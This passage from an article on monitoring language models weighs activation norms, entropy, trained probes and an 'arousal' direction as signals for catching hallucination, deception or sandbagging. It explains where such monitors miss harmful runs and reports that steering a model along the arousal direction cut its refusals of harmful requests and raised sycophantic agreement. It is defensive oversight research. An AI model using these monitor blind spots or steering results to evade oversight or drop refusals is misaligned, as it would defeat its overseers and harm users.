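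The gain is smaller if the harmless runs that trigger the signal, such as long and difficult proofs, also tend to mislead the reviewer. If the reviewer judged 10 per cent of the flagged harmless runs to be harmful, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and only 7 per cent of the runs judged harmful would actually be so.

Overseers of models have better follow-up checks than polygraph examiners do. They can read everything the model wrote, rerun the model from the same point with one thing changed, or apply a probe.

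### When a ranking is enough

A signal can be useful even if only 0.8 per cent of the runs it flags are harmful. In the example, the 10,070 flagged runs include 80 harmful ones, while the same number of runs picked at random would include about ten. An overseer with limited time to read transcripts would therefore find about eight times as many harmful runs by starting with the flagged ones. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why the signal is high. It only has to rank harmful runs above harmless ones more often than chance would, and more often than a simpler measure such as answer length.

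Allocating computation requires similarly little from a signal. If the signal predicts which questions would benefit from another attempt, an operator can use more computation on those. A wrong prediction wastes some computation or leaves one answer slightly worse. The best results for the norm and the deep-thinking ratio are evidence for this kind of use, because they came from choosing between answers to the same question.

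A signal can also help find unusual inputs. A reading far outside its normal range suggests that a prompt differs from the ones the operator tested the model on, perhaps because it contains a corrupted file, an unfamiliar language or an attempted attack. In the experiments on cognitive load, for example, adding dozens of irrelevant problems to a prompt sharply lowered the norm. The overseer still has to look at the prompt to find out what is unusual about it.

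It is much harder to justify concluding from a single signal that a model is deceiving someone, planning something or holding back its abilities. The signal would have to rise when the model did these things and seldom rise when it was doing honest, difficult work. Nobody has shown that the norm, output entropy or any other global statistic is that selective.

Holding back is especially hard to detect with an effort signal, because it isn't clear whether it should raise or lower the signal. A model that deliberately fails a test might skip the work, which should lower the signal. Or it might work out the right answer and then think of a believable wrong one, which should raise it. An overseer who is suspicious of the model could therefore treat either a high or a low reading as support.

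Low readings shouldn't reassure an overseer either, since harmful behaviour may be easy. Copying a customer's password into an email is much simpler than proving a theorem. Suppose there are 100 harmful runs, which take no more effort than other runs, and an overseer reads only the tenth of transcripts with the highest effort. About 90 of the harmful runs will go unread, or more if they are easier than average. Reading a random 1 per cent of the low-effort transcripts would give the overseer a 60 per cent chance of coming across at least one of those 90.

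### Global statistics against trained probes

Because probes need labelled examples, it matters how much better they are than statistics that don't. Several recent papers tested both on the same answers, mostly to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used similar data with Qwen2.5-7B. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) both examined answers to factual questions. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tried to predict when an irrelevant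 detail would lower a model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem.

| Target | Statistic | AUC of statistic | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names, dates and citations (Obeso and colleagues) | Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Hallucinated tokens in long answers (*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*) | Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Hallucinated answers in HaluEval-QA (*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*) | Attention entropy | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.997 or more |
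| Hallucinated answers to trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*) | Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant details (Mishra and colleagues) | Output entropy, fitted to labels | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Perplexity, which here measures how low a probability the model gave each token it wrote, did worst. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the non-hallucinated tokens in long factual answers, it caught only 9 per cent of the hallucinated ones, slightly fewer than random flagging would have caught. The probe caught 69 per cent at the same false alarm rate. On short trivia answers, perplexity's AUC was only 0.30, which suggests that the model was usually more confident when it hallucinated.

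The probes' scores depend on the quality of their labels and the length of the answers they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues had a version of Claude label each name, date or citation after checking it on the web. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84 per cent. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers worked less well on long ones.

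The near-perfect results on HaluEval-QA are probably not representative. Attention entropy scored 0.87 to 0.94 in the first block of the network, before much processing. This suggests that the false answers differed from the true ones in some superficial way, such as length or wording, and the probes could have used that difference too. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes scored 0.90 to 0.93.

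Probes don't always perform best. Semantic entropy beat two different probes on trivia questions, though it requires the model to answer each question several times. On medical questions, it scored 0.69 and the better probe scored 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average improbability of the answer's tokens also scored 0.69 and takes almost no computation. An overseer who has few labels, or labels from a different kind of question, may therefore do just as well with a simple statistic.

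Mishra and colleagues ran perhaps the fairest comparison, because they fitted a small classifier to output entropy with the same labels they used for the probe. They wrote each physics problem in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail. In one problem, about the kinetic energy of an object in a laboratory, only the area of the laboratory's floor changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer every time, but its probability for that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area went from 10 to 80 square metres. The probe and output entropy predicted this kind of sensitivity about equally well, and the small difference between them may be due to chance.

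On 15 new sets of problems, the probe's AUC was 0.82 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 among problems with the same kind of irrelevant detail. Some kinds of detail affect the model much more often than others, so the probe probably got part of its overall score by detecting which kind was present.

None of these scores concerns deliberate deception, which should be harder to detect from uncertainty than hallucination is. A model that invents a date may have spread its probability over several dates, which would raise its entropy, whereas a model that lies may concentrate its probability on one answer.

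### The arousal direction

Researchers have found something in language models that they call arousal, but it is quite different from a global statistic. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, started with a collection of 211,225 short texts that people had labelled with emotions such as anger, joy and relief. For each emotion, they took the average hidden state for texts with that label and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate each emotion from very calm to very activated. They then looked for a direction in the hidden state along which the emotions lined up with these ratings. A text's arousal is its position along that direction:

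a = (h − μ) · w

where h is the hidden state, μ is an average hidden state and w is the arousal direction, with length 1. In a network with two entries, suppose μ is zero and w is (0.6, 0.8). The hidden states (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have a norm of 5, but their arousal is 5 and 0.

So this measure is closer to a probe than to the norm, and like a probe it needs labels. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used labelled texts. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. In 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32, the resulting map significantly matched human ratings of how pleasant and how activating each emotion is.

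To test what the direction does, Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote. Stronger steering made the text more emotionally intense, by up to half a point on a five-point scale, without making it noticeably more positive or negative. It also made the model more compliant. With fairly strong steering, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 59.5 per cent. On questions about politics, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 84 per cent of the time, up from 78. Steering in the opposite direction lowered agreement to 61 per cent.

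The researchers think steering affects refusals largely through vocabulary. Most of Llama's refusals begin with "I can't", and steering towards higher arousal makes words like these less probable. When they prevented the model from adjusting its scores for 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent even without steering.

These experiments show that changing the arousal direction changes what the model writes, but not that a high reading means the model is about to comply with a harmful request. An excited story about a football match should also give a high reading. The direction also correlates only weakly with people's ratings of individual words (0.23 over 44,728 words), although arousal may depend on context that single words lack. And no evidence links it to effort, since a model could write a calm but very difficult proof, or a furious insult that takes no thought.

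### Conditions for using a signal

An overseer first needs to know the signal's normal range, which depends on the layer, the kind of token, the length of the text and its subject. One way to allow for this is to compare each reading with others from the same group:

z = (s − average for the group) / (standard deviation for the group)

Suppose the norm at one layer averages 100 for prose and 130 for code, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A norm of 135 is then 3.5 standard deviations above average for prose but only 0.5 above average for code. If readings follow a normal distribution, a single threshold of 125 would flag 69 per cent of code tokens and fewer than 1 per cent of prose tokens, so it would mostly detect code.

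With 36 layers, five kinds of token, four ranges of length and five subjects, the overseer would need a baseline for each of 3,600 combinations, each with enough examples to be reliable. Choosing one layer in advance reduces this to 100.

The kind of token can matter even within one false statement. Once a model has invented a person's first name, it may be quite certain about which surname should follow. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) therefore scores tokens separately by their position in a hallucinated passage. It also calculates the AUC both within single answers and over the whole dataset. An overseer deciding which part of an answer to check needs the AUC within answers, because a signal can have a high overall AUC just by picking out the worst answers.

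Even a large set of harmless examples leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes how researchers set the threshold of a deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B using 1,000 ordinary samples. If ten of 1,000 samples exceed a threshold, the estimated false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the signal detects 80 per cent of harmful runs, the chance that a flagged run is harmful could then be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent.

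Controls should match the cases of interest in everything except the behaviour the signal is supposed to detect. To test a signal for deception, researchers could ask a model the same questions with and without a reason to lie, including some that are hard to answer honestly. If the signal is as high for hard honest answers as for lies, it is detecting difficulty. Mishra and colleagues matched their cases well by writing four versions of each physics problem. They used algebra software to confirm that the detail they changed between versions could not affect the answer, and they kept all versions of a problem together when they split the data into training and test sets.

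Developers need to repeat the calibration whenever they train the model further. Suppose norms average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the overseer sets a threshold of 123 so that about 1 per cent of harmless readings exceed it. If further training makes every norm 10 per cent larger, about 12 per cent will exceed the threshold, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Differences between models can be larger still. Sun, Yan and colleagues had to steer two Qwen3 models about seven times as strongly as Llama to get a comparable change in behaviour. An operator can detect shifts between versions of a model by running each new version on a fixed set of harmless and harmful test cases. If developers train a model to raise or lower a signal, the signal may stop tracking what it tracked before.
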